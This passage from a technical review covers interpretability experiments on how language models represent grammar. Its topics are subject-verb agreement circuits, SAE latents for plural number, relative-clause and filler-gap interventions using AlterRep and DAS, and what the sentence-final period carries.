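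J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t') / ∂h(ℓ, t).

The directions are the rows of W·J(ℓ), where W is the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores. A representation counts as verbalizable if a sum of a few of these directions approximates it well.

An appendix applies this to SAEs, including one with a million latents halfway through the model. It scores each latent's direction against the whole vocabulary and measures how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens. Even at the layer where the share was highest, only about 15% of latents passed the threshold, leaving out those that simply promote the next token. Four examples show the range:

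| What the latent responds to | Sharpness of the peak |
|---|---|
| limits and ranges of numbers | 20.9 |
| first digit of a page range in a citation | 0.5 |
| loop variable in a loop that counts down | 0.3 |
| section headers in academic papers | 0.3 |

The Anthropic researchers report that syntactic and bookkeeping latents dominate the low end of the scale. They do not count the latents of each type, and their three low-scoring examples concern code and document format, not subjects or clauses. The appendix shows that most latents are outside the verbalizable set, but it does not show what share of them encode grammar.

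Their experiments with tense and parts of speech provide more direct evidence. In one, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the strongest verbalizable tokens. It did appear, at three positions, when the model was asked which part of speech would come next. In another, the researchers built a linear probe for past tense and removed its verbalizable component. A real past-tense sentence raised the probe's output by about six standard deviations, although the word "past" remained far down the ranking. Telling the model to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past raised "past" in the ranking but hardly changed the probe's output. The model thus seems to represent a sentence's tense separately from the word for that tense.

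The researchers also suppressed the verbalizable representations by removing the ten strongest token directions at each position, across a range of layers. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell almost to zero. Performance on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable, barely changed.

Judging acceptability therefore does not seem to require the verbalizable representations, but neither do several tasks that have little to do with grammar, such as classifying sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. The ablation also excluded the tokens the model was most likely to output next, and it left most of each vector in place, because the verbalizable part accounts for at most 10% of the variance. Finding the directions that acceptability judgements depend on would require removing grammatical information specifically.

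## Interventions on the number of the subject

In English, a present-tense verb must match its subject in number. If a direction in a noun's vector encodes that the noun is plural, moving the vector of "key" along it should make the model continue "The key" with "are" instead of "is", without changing most other predictions. Few grammatical properties have such a specific effect on the next word, so subject–verb agreement has become the standard test of whether a model uses the grammatical information that researchers find in its vectors.

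### Measuring the effect of an intervention

Most versions of the test put another noun, called a distractor, between the subject and the verb, such as "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets". *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts a model as passing only if it chooses the right verb for both a singular and a plural subject. Otherwise a model that always prefers singular verbs would pass half the items. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found this preference in eleven Pythia models early in training.

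A common measure is the log-odds of the two verb forms:

L = ln(p(is) / p(are)).

L is positive if the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are", and negative if it gives "are" the higher probability. The effect of an intervention is the change in L. Yao and colleagues measured L in the fully trained Pythia-1B on 192 pairs of sentences, before and after intervening on a small set of components. The table shows their averages as if every pair were the example pair and every intervention started from the singular sentence.

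| Input | Intervention | L | Preferred verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | none | +3.48 | "is", by a factor of 32 |
| The keys to the cabinets | none | −3.48 | "are", by a factor of 32 |
| The key to the cabinets | activations from the plural sentence | −2.29 | "are", by a factor of 10 |
| The key to the cabinets | average activations | +0.76 | "is", by a factor of 2 |

Patching in the activations from the plural sentence lowered L by 5.77, which is 83% of the 6.96 drop caused by changing the noun itself. Yao and colleagues call this percentage sufficiency. Mean ablation lowered L by 2.72 from its original value of 3.48, a 78% reduction, and they call this percentage necessity.

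### Three changes with the same result

An intervention that turns "is" into "are" may have changed the number of "key", made "cabinets" the subject instead of "key", or changed only the verb form that the model is about to predict. After "The key to the cabinets", all three have the same result. A singular distractor separates the change of subject from the other two:

| What the intervention changes | Verb after "The key to the cabinets" | Verb after "The key to the cabinet" |
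|---|---|---|
| nothing | is | is |
| the number of "key" | are | are |
| which noun is the subject | are | is |
| the predicted verb form | are | are |

Researchers can separate the noun's number from the verb form by comparing interventions at different tokens. A change at "key" should affect the verb and also later words that depend on the noun's number, such as "it" or "them". A change at the last token before the verb mainly affects the next word.

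### A circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head

The components in the experiment on Pythia-1B were 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Researchers call a set of components that together produce much of a behavior a circuit. Ten of the neurons act at the subject noun, in layers 1 to 12 (the model has 16 layers, numbered from 0). They are highly active on plural nouns, but no more active on singular nouns than on words that are not nouns. The head, in layer 13, carries the signal to the last token, where the other eight neurons, in the last two layers, adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Most of the head's effect comes from a single direction. Patching this direction alone had a sufficiency of 71%, while patching the head's other 255 dimensions moved L slightly the wrong way.

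The ten neurons at the noun therefore isolate the noun's number, and the eight at the last token isolate the verb form. The experiment does not isolate the noun's role as subject, because the same noun is the subject in both sentences of a pair. The circuit worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a sufficiency of 82%, so it probably does not depend on the subject's fixed position in the templates. But it failed on templates with an added adverb, and the head may still be finding, for example, the first noun rather than the grammatical subject.

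The same model can also use different circuits at different points in training. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of its training and at first relied on two heads in its last layer. The head in layer 13 took over later, although accuracy stayed high throughout. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found no circuit in GPT-2 whose ablation substantially reduced agreement, and suggested that several circuits may compute the subject's number redundantly.

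### How models mark plural nouns

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced grammatical number through the six-layer Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the model's input vectors, on the output of every attention and MLP block, and on the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores. Their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in the subject's number, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park".

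They measured the preference for singular verbs with 367 verb pairs instead of one. "Is" and "has" also help form the progressive and perfect tenses, so an effect on either verb's pair alone could be an effect on tense rather than number. Their score B adds up the log-odds of the singular and plural forms. It gives more weight to verbs that are likely in context, and discounts interventions that change which verb comes next or whether a verb comes next at all.

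To test a latent, they gave it the value it has in the other sentence of the pair. The strength of the effect is the share of the natural difference in B that this one change reproduces. For a plural sentence that receives the singular value, it is

(B(plural, patched) − B(plural)) / (B(singular) − B(plural)).

A strength of 0 means no effect, and a strength of 1 means the model's preference became the same as for the singular sentence.

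A latent also had to have clearly different values in singular and plural sentences without any intervention. This requirement matters because the model can respond to a latent that it doesn't use for agreement with the main subject. For example, setting one latent high after a relative clause reliably produced plural verbs, but its normal value there depended on the noun inside the clause, not on the main subject.

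Nearly all the latents for number at the noun were active on plurals and had low activation on singulars. In Pythia-70M, up to eight such latents in the input vectors influenced the verb. Different latents were most active on different kinds of noun: one on people and organizations ("writers", "companies"), another on objects ("lamps", "wires"), and a third on words from art, learning and religion ("poems", "saints").

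Solinsky and Pakhomov repeated this part of the study on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, where a single latent dominated. The table gives the strength of each model's main plural latent. "Removing" the latent means setting it in a plural sentence to the value it has in a singular one, and "adding" it means the reverse.

| Model | Position of the subject | Removing plural | Adding plural |
|---|---|---|---|
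| Pythia-70M | before a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | before a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | directly before the verb | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | before a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | before a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | directly before the verb | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | before a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
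| Llama 3.1 8B | before a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | directly before the verb | 0.88 | 0.96 |

These interventions isolate the noun's number, because input vectors contain no information about the noun's role. However, the strengths of the eight latents in Pythia-70M add up to 3.60 before a relative clause, probably because their directions overlap, so the strengths are not separate shares of the effect.

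Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural and treat singular as the default. SAE training could produce some of this asymmetry. Since singular nouns are more common, an SAE can use fewer latents per token by building the singular into its general noun latents and adding a correction for plurals. But the neurons at the noun in Pythia-1B show the same pattern without an SAE, which suggests that the asymmetry is partly in the models. The Llama results fit the conclusion less well, since adding the plural had a larger effect than removing it.

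### Routes from the noun to the verb

In "The man that the dog", the last token is the subject of the next verb, so the subject's number is already available at the position where the model predicts that verb. For longer sentences, Solinsky and Pakhomov found two routes by which the number reaches that position in Pythia-70M.

The direct route uses attention from the last token to the subject noun. Setting a plural latent at "dogs" to its singular value moved a latent for plural verbs at the last token 75% of the way to its own singular value.

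The indirect route passes through the token just after the noun, such as "that". At that token, two latents in the third layer, one for singular and one for plural, have opposing effects on a plural-verb latent in the fifth layer. A plural noun acts partly by suppressing the singular latent, which would otherwise suppress the plural-verb latent. Similarly, the main effect of a plural noun at the output is to suppress a latent that favors singular verbs by default.

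The indirect route also causes errors. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the plural-verb latent set by "boys" stays active throughout the relative clause. Removing this latent from the last token eliminated much of the distraction from "boys". The latent comes closest to encoding the number of the main subject specifically, since it reflects "boys" even at "mother". However, the main subject was also the first noun in all the test sentences, so the latent may instead track the first noun's number.

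Solinsky and Pakhomov expected an attention head to find the subject through a "subject" latent shared by its queries and keys, but could not find one. They ablated each of 1,024 latents in the query of an important head. About 11.0% of these ablations cut the transfer of number by more than half, compared with 11.6% for random directions. The study isolates the noun's number and the verb form, but does not show how the model identifies the subject.

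### From earlier circuits to larger models

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already found two pathways in Pythia-70M for agreement across a relative clause. One detects the subject's number and promotes matching verbs, and the other carries the number to the end of the clause. The annotated circuit had 86 nodes, mostly SAE latents, and was far from complete. With everything outside it set to average values, the model kept only 21% of its preference for the correct verb.

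In one study of four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes could explain most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it with a circuit of neurons took about 1,500 neurons. *RelP* (2025) reports the same contrast, which seemed to show that neurons are a poor unit for describing agreement.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced most of the difference to how researchers had defined and selected neurons. Using the activations inside the MLP blocks instead of the blocks' outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the preference for the correct verb in Llama 3.1 8B, and tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported this. The small size of the circuits has therefore carried over to larger models, but Arora and colleagues'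 measure does not test whether the same two pathways exist there. Their sentence pairs vary only the subject's number, so their circuits combine the noun's number with the verb form.

### Number and other concepts across languages

If a model represents number abstractly, a number direction found in one language should also work in another. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found such a direction in Gemma 2B, in the output of one attention head at the last token. Adding the English direction made the model predict plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The other top predictions stayed mostly the same.

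This intervention isolates the number signal that selects the verb form, because it acts after the model has processed the noun. Unlike the latents at the noun, this signal represents singular and plural in the same way. A neuron that takes it as input promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a corresponding head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction flipped the verb's number after plural Spanish subjects but only weakened the preference for singular verbs after singular ones.

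Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. Their prompts asked for the present-tense form of a verb after a pronoun, such as "he" or "they". They patched each attention head and found that the important heads were more similar between two languages with verb endings for person and number than between a language with these endings and one without. English was more similar to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. The pronoun was the only possible subject, so the experiment isolates the choice of verb form. The results may not generalize beyond prompts that resemble grammar exercises.

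*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* covers concepts beyond agreement, including gender and tense, in 23 languages. For each concept and language, the researchers trained a linear probe on the sum of a sentence's token vectors at layer 16 of 32. They then selected the 32 SAE latents that most influenced the probe's output. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

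Ablating every selected latent that mattered in at least two languages reduced the probes' accuracy in Llama 3 to 61% on average. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these latents reduced it to 64%. But the researchers had chosen the latents for their influence on the probes, so the drop is not evidence that the model needs them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) also identified 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B that are each specific to one language, mostly in the middle to late layers.

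To test how the shared latents affect output, researchers raised one of them well above its normal range at each new token while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. For some concepts, changing one latent was not enough, and some interventions produced garbled text.

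These experiments do not isolate the number of the subject. A probe on summed vectors cannot identify which noun is plural, and raising a plural latent during translation can change nouns as well as verbs. Some latents that strongly affected the probes also did not have a similar effect on the translations.

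## Interventions on clause boundaries and embedded clauses

The agreement experiments changed a noun's number, but the right verb form also depends on which clause the verb belongs to. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the relative clause "the officers love" ends just before "is". A model that treated the next verb as part of that clause might choose "are" to agree with "officers". If a model uses information about clauses to choose the verb form, changing that information in its vectors should change the form it chooses.

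Such a change might alter a marker of the clause, which would affect every later choice that depends on the clause, or it might alter only the model's prediction of what comes next.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses information about the boundaries of relative clauses. Their method, AlterRep, starts with linear classifiers that distinguish BERT's vectors for words inside a relative clause from its vectors for words outside one. The same words appear in both positions in the training sentences. For example, "book" is inside the relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside any relative clause in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All verbs were in the past tense to keep the classifiers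 from learning number agreement.

The researchers trained eight classifiers in succession with the procedure from *Null It Out*, in which each new classifier sees only what the earlier ones have left. This gives eight directions w₁ to w₈ at right angles to each other. They then split a word's vector h into its components along these directions and a remainder n:

h = n + Σ (wᵢ·h)wᵢ.

The remainder stays as it is. Slightly rewritten, with directions of length one, the two altered vectors are

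h(inside) = n + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h(outside) = n − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ.

The absolute values put the first vector on the "inside" side of all eight classifiers and the second on the "outside" side, wherever the word started. The number α sets the size of the change. Suppose there is only one direction, w = (1, 0), and a verb outside the clause has the vector (−0.5, 2):

| Version of the vector | α = 1 | α = 4 |
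|---|---|---|
| inside | (0.5, 2) | (2, 2) |
| outside | (−0.5, 2) | (−2, 2) |

At α = 1, the inside version is a mirror image of the original. The main experiments used α = 4, which also exaggerates the difference.

The researchers masked the main verb, altered the vector at the masked position in one layer and let the remaining layers run. They measured the probability of error, which is the wrong form's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". Making the vector represent the verb as inside the clause should increase errors, and making it represent the verb as outside should reduce them. Both effects should appear only if the nouns inside and outside the clause differ in number, unlike in "The skater that the officer loves is happy", where both nouns call for "is".

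Moving the verb inward should favor "are" when "skater" is outside the clause and "officers" is inside, and "is" when "skaters" is outside and "officer" is inside. A direction that only promoted plural verbs would instead increase errors in the first case and reduce them in the second.

### Effects on agreement in BERT

The predicted pattern appeared in layers 5 to 8 of the 12-layer BERT. The table lists the largest effects for sentences whose two nouns differ in number.

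| Verb moved | Sentences | Change in error probability | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside | all | +14 points | 7 |
| outside | all | −2 points | 6 |
| outside | those BERT had got wrong | −16 points | 6 |

The initial error probability was only 8%, which left little room for improvement, and the 2-point drop was within the margin of error. The intervention switched BERT to the correct verb in up to 30% of the sentences it had originally got wrong. The 14-point increase raised the average error probability to only about 22%, so BERT still gave the correct verb a higher probability on average. BERT may have other cues to the right noun, or the eight directions may capture only part of its information about the clause.

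Classifiers could tell whether a word was inside or outside the clause with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the input, but interventions had the predicted effect only in the middle layers (12 to 17 in the 24-layer BERT). A change in an early layer may not last because later layers can recover the clause information from the other words, whose vectors are unchanged. By the late layers, the model may already have selected a verb form. Smaller versions of BERT showed part of the pattern in some middle or later layers, and a two-layer version showed none of it.

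Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether directions learned from one type of relative clause worked on the others. They used five types, including clauses with and without "that" and passive clauses such as "that was welcomed by the employee". The directions transferred, but with smaller effects, so BERT's encoding of relative clauses seems to be partly shared and partly specific to each type. This encoding did not extend to every embedded clause. The interventions had no significant effect on sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer was nice", where the last verb is in an embedded clause that is not a relative clause. If BERT marked all embedded clauses alike, moving this verb outside the clause should have made it agree more often with "bankers".

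As a control, the researchers repeated the intervention with ten sets of random directions. These produced at most very small changes, which did not match the predictions. The comparison may not be quite fair, because eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space account for only about 1% of a vector's squared length on average. If the trained directions account for more, intervening on them moved the vector farther. But if that larger change had done general damage, errors should also have increased in sentences without a relative clause. They did not at α = 4, though they rose somewhat at α = 8.

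A more serious problem is that in three of the five clause types, the noun inside the clause is not its subject, so no verb should agree with it. In "The officers that love the skater are nice", the subject of "love" is "that", which stands for "officers", and "skater" is the object. The noun inside the clause is not the subject in the two passive types either. The main results are averages over all five types, so some of the added errors may come from agreement with a nearby noun rather than with the subject of the inner clause.

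AlterRep also assumes that the remainder n holds everything else the model needs. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested this assumption in BERT for another property, the grammatical number of the subject. They used separately trained probes to check whether an intervention changed the subject's number without changing that of the noun nearest the verb. They found a trade-off between these two goals, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that change a property, including AlterRep, were more reliable than methods that remove it. But linear methods did better in late layers and non-linear ones in early and intermediate layers, so AlterRep, a linear method, may not be the best tool for the layers where the relative-clause effect appeared.

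### Fillers, gaps and distributed alignment search

Researchers can also study embedded clauses by looking at what is missing from them. In "I know what the boy ate", "what" is the object of "ate", so no object follows the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty object position the gap. "I know that the boy ate it" has no filler, and the object follows the verb as usual. A model should therefore predict a period after "I know what the man built" and a word such as "it" after "I know that the man built".

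Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for a direction that carries this difference in three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search (DAS). Activation patching replaces a whole vector with the one from another sentence, whereas this form of DAS replaces only the component along one learned direction. If b is a vector from the sentence with "that", s is the corresponding vector from the sentence with "what", and a is the direction, with length one, the new vector is

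b' = b + (s·a − b·a)a.

For example, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 0) and s = (2, 3). Then b·a = 0.6 and s·a = 3.6, so b' = (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 2.4). The new vector b' has the same component along a as s, and the same component perpendicular to a as b.

DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the direction along which an intervention makes the model predict the word that fits the other sentence. It therefore learns directly from the output it is supposed to change, whereas AlterRep's classifiers learn only from clause labels, not from the verb form they later affect.

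The researchers trained directions at every layer and word position, and measured success by the change in log-odds, as in the agreement experiments. They used seven constructions with fillers, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the chair that the man built". Directions trained on six of these also worked on the seventh. The directions had much less effect on subject–verb agreement, and on a control in which the choice between a period and a pronoun depended on whether the verb takes an object ("ran" or "liked"). They therefore do more than promote periods over pronouns. Transfer was stronger when both fillers referred to people or both to things, although this doesn't affect the grammar.

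### From one clause to two

A filler can also belong to a gap in a more deeply embedded clause, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues took directions trained on shorter sentences like "I know who the man liked" and applied them to the longer ones, at the corresponding positions in both clauses.

| Position | Effect of the short-sentence direction |
|---|---|
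| who | above chance |
| the nurse | above chance |
| said | drops |
| that the | low |
| man | recovering |
| liked | clearly above chance |

The researchers attribute the early success to the causal mask. Up to "nurse", the model has no input indicating that the sentence will contain another clause, so it processes the words as it would in a short sentence. But they measured the effect after "liked", at the end of the longer sentence, so a change made at "who" must have carried over into the inner clause.

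They explain the drop at "said" by the kind of verb. "Said" introduces a clause, whereas the verbs at this position in the short sentences, such as "liked", take an object. Timing may also play a part. In a short sentence, the gap comes right after the verb, so a direction learned there may encode that the object is missing at this point. At "said", the gap is still several words away. At the later "liked", the gap comes next, and the direction works again.

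Boguraev and colleagues conclude that transfer between main and embedded clauses is not strong, although their results at the last verb are clearly above chance. The results at each position are more informative than this overall conclusion. They suggest that the model reuses part of the same process when it reaches the gap, but they don't identify a representation of the boundary between the two clauses.

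### Learned directions on new vocabulary

Because DAS learns from the desired output, it may find a direction that works only for the words in its training sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* tested this on the same seven constructions, mainly in the 16-layer Pythia-1B. It used one test set with the training vocabulary and another with different words and sentence templates. Directions learned from whole residual-stream vectors failed to generalize to the second set, while activation patching gave consistent results on both. DAS came closer to the patching results when applied to single attention heads.

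This failure could arise if the correct answers in training are always "." and "him". A direction that raises the score of "." relative to "him" would then do well in training, but it might have no effect on "her" or on a question mark. Patching cannot overfit in this way because it has no training step. However, it is less specific, since it transfers everything that differs between the two sentences.

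In all seven constructions, patching identified the same three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from 0). Early MLP blocks process the filler, these heads carry the information to the last token, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. The same heads mattered in 20 natural sentences. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a mechanism common to all the constructions, in early to middle layers.

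The researchers did not find a shared mechanism for negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. In "No patient liked any", for example, "no" makes "any" possible. The components that mattered and their depth varied across eight such contexts. Patching therefore does not produce the agreement seen among the filler constructions for just any set of related sentences.

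To check whether the three heads matter in other sentences, the researchers multiplied the heads' outputs by 1.5 or 2 and tested Pythia-1B on the minimal pairs in BLiMP. Accuracy on sentences with fillers rose or stayed the same. Accuracy also rose for subject–verb agreement across a prepositional phrase or a relative clause, although none of the three is the layer 13 head that Yao and colleagues found carrying the subject's number. The researchers suggest that the three heads track hierarchical structure more generally, but stronger attention to distant words might also explain the gains.

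Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, partly address the concern about overfitting. In four models, they trained DAS directions in one language and tested them in others. The directions for both agreement and gaps transferred, more strongly between languages with similar syntax. They then tested the directions on output words absent from training, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are". For agreement, the effect on these words was consistently larger than on unrelated words like "dog" and "give". For gaps, it was also larger, but the difference was mostly not significant, perhaps because only seven languages were available. The sentences leading up to the new words were the same kind as in training, so this was an easier test than changing both the vocabulary and the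 templates.

### Gaps that the model accepts to different degrees

Gaps are less acceptable in some structures than in others. Most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but not "I know what she hates art and loves", although both join two verb phrases with "and". If a model treated all such phrases as closed to fillers, it should reject a gap in both. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) tested 25 models on 33 such phrases, which people had rated in an earlier study. The correlation between these ratings and the strength of a model's preference for a gap ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

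They then trained DAS directions on simple sentences like "I saw what she got" in three small models and applied them to the joined phrases. The directions had larger effects in phrases where the model more strongly predicted a gap. The models therefore seem to use their usual process for gaps in these phrases too, but suppress it more in some than in others.

To find out what causes the suppression, the researchers trained new directions on pairs of clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable phrases. Positions along these directions also tracked the model's preference in intermediate cases. But the acceptable phrases tend to have different first verbs than the unacceptable ones, such as "looked", which takes no object. A classifier given only static word vectors for the first verb phrase correctly separated all 16 clear cases, so the directions may reflect verb choice as much as sentence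 structure.

### A clause marker or an expectation about the next word

The filler-gap experiments are mainly evidence about when a model expects a gap. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied DAS to a small model trained on about 100 million words, searching for a variable that represents whether a filler is present. This variable affects whether the model expects a gap. A model could keep track of an unused filler until it reaches a verb with no object, and never record where any clause begins or ends. The heads found by patching may likewise track only fillers, since the sentence pairs differ in whether they contain a filler and not in where their clauses end.

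| Method | What selects the direction or component | Output tested | Closest interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | labels for words inside and outside relative clauses | verb number | membership in a relative clause |
| DAS on fillers | the desired next word | gap or object | an expected gap |
| Patching on fillers | effect on the next word, without training | gap or object | transfer of information about the filler |

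AlterRep comes closer to showing a clause marker. Its classifiers learned nothing about which verb form to prefer, yet the same intervention can favor "is" or "are" depending on the nouns, which an expectation of one particular word could not explain. But the intervention changes whether the model represents a word as inside a relative clause, which is different from a signal at the boundary itself. The evidence also comes only from BERT, which uses the words on both sides of the verb it predicts. A model with a causal mask has to predict the main verb at the last word of the relative clause, when the clause could still continue.

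*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma can follow if "the bill" is the object of "signed", and "was" can follow if "the bill" starts the main clause. The paper looks for SAE latents in Pythia-70M that influence this choice. One of them, in layer 4 of 6, is a possible boundary signal because it responds to the ends of subordinate clauses. Another responds to the subjects of embedded clauses.

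The SAE was trained without clause labels, but both example texts for the clause-end latent have an opening phrase or clause that ends in a comma. The latent could therefore represent the end of a clause or only that a comma is likely to come next. The wider circuit is also incomplete. On a scale where 1 means the selected latents reproduce the model's normal preference, the circuit for this type of sentence scored 3.48, and the circuit for another type scored 0.20.

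Testing whether one intervention changes both verb agreement and the need for an object would better distinguish the explanations. In "the film that the critic praised", the verb can lack an object because it is inside a relative clause. If AlterRep's directions mark the clause, using them to represent "praised" as outside it should make the model predict an object, just as representing a main verb as inside one changes the agreement the model predicts. If the directions affect only agreement, they are probably not a general marker of relative clauses.

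## What the period at the end of a sentence carries

In a model with a causal mask, a token's vector can draw only on the text up to that token. In "The writers are praised by the critic.", the vector of "critic" can draw on every word, but the sentence might still continue with "of the newspaper". The period is the first token at which the model has both the whole sentence and a sign that it has ended. A summary stored there would be convenient because later tokens could get it from a single vector.

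### Rebuilding the text from one token

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the language model to reproduce the earlier text from it. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that this copy gives to the true text, so a low score means the token carries a lot of context.

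Razzhigaev and colleagues scored tokens from Wikipedia articles in models of the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest scores in every model, and prepositions also scored low. Adjectives and especially nouns scored high. They suggest that models use seemingly unimportant tokens to aggregate memory or overall meaning.

This ranking is not specific to the ends of sentences, since "the" usually comes in the middle of a sentence and the punctuation marks include commas. A simpler explanation is that a noun's vector has to represent the noun's own meaning, while "the" and the period have little meaning of their own, which leaves more room for context. Because the method pools all layers, it also cannot show at which layer the context enters the vector.

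In another test, the researchers deleted all punctuation from the input. This lowered the accuracy of four models by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. But some loss would be likely even if periods held no summary, because without punctuation a model also has to infer where sentences end, in text unlike most of its training data.

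### Setting vectors to zero

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed the vectors and left the text intact. They used the small GPT-2, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" After further training on this task, they reached 93% to 96% accuracy.

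The researchers zeroed the vectors of all tokens except the periods and the question mark, one layer at a time. If accuracy stayed high, they called the punctuation sufficient at that layer. In the reverse test, they zeroed only the punctuation and called it necessary if accuracy collapsed.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 7 to 11 | 7 to 11 |
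| DeepSeek (24 layers) | first and last | first |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

In GPT-2, the late effect comes mostly from the question mark. In the last five layers, keeping only its vector preserved accuracy, and zeroing only its vector destroyed it. This is partly expected because the question mark ends the prompt, and a model normally computes its answer at the last token. The periods matter earlier. Zeroing their vectors in layers 0 to 4 lowered accuracy sharply, although keeping only those vectors was not enough to preserve it. Keeping only the periods' vectors did preserve accuracy at layer 7, where Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the periods to the question mark.

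Zeroing has side effects that make such results hard to interpret. A zeroed token does not disappear, because later tokens still attend to it. In a head without bias terms, its key is zero, so its attention score is 0 and it adds e⁰ = 1 to the total that the softmax divides by. Suppose that a head gives a period a score of 2 and each of 19 other tokens a score of −2. The period's share of the attention is

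e² / (e² + 19e⁻²) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.57) = 0.74.

If the researcher zeroes the other 19 tokens, the period's share of attention falls to 7.39 / (7.39 + 19) = 0.28, although the period itself hasn't changed. If the other scores had been 1 instead of −2, zeroing would have raised the share from 0.13 to 0.28. Zeroing tokens can therefore change accuracy by shifting attention as well as by removing information.

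One result in GPT-2 suggests a problem of this kind. At layer 4, the question mark's vector was sufficient when every other vector was set to zero, but accuracy was low when only the periods' vectors were. The model therefore did worse with more of its input intact. Chauhan and colleagues propose that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the periods and varied the share of other tokens left intact from one in 15 to four in five. Accuracy fell gradually as the share grew.

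Replacing a vector with one from another prompt avoids the unnatural zeros. The researchers took a prompt that began "Dave is nice." and replaced the vector of its first period with the one from a prompt that began "Ben is purple." They then asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the second prompt in about 60% of cases when they replaced the vector at layer 4, and in about 20% at other layers. The rate in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, but less abruptly. In Gemma, the replacement had almost no effect.

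They also exchanged the vectors of all the words in the first sentence, but not the period. This worked well in the earliest layers and much less well after that. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the decline coincided with the peak in the effect of exchanging the period, as expected if the period takes over information from the words at about layer 4. This is better evidence for a summary than the zeroing results, but only in two of the three models. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the difference might be due to how much text each model can process, or to Gemma's training on the outputs of a larger model. The additional training may also contribute, since it changed all of GPT-2's weights but used a much lighter method for the other two. It may even have taught GPT-2 to collect facts at periods, because every prompt was a list of short factual sentences.

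### Words bound to roles

None of these experiments shows how a period's vector could store a sentence. The vector would have to record both the words and their arrangement. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. Such a representation is a sum of outer products f ⊗ r, where f is a vector for a word and r is a vector for its role. Zhang and McCoy also propose this form.

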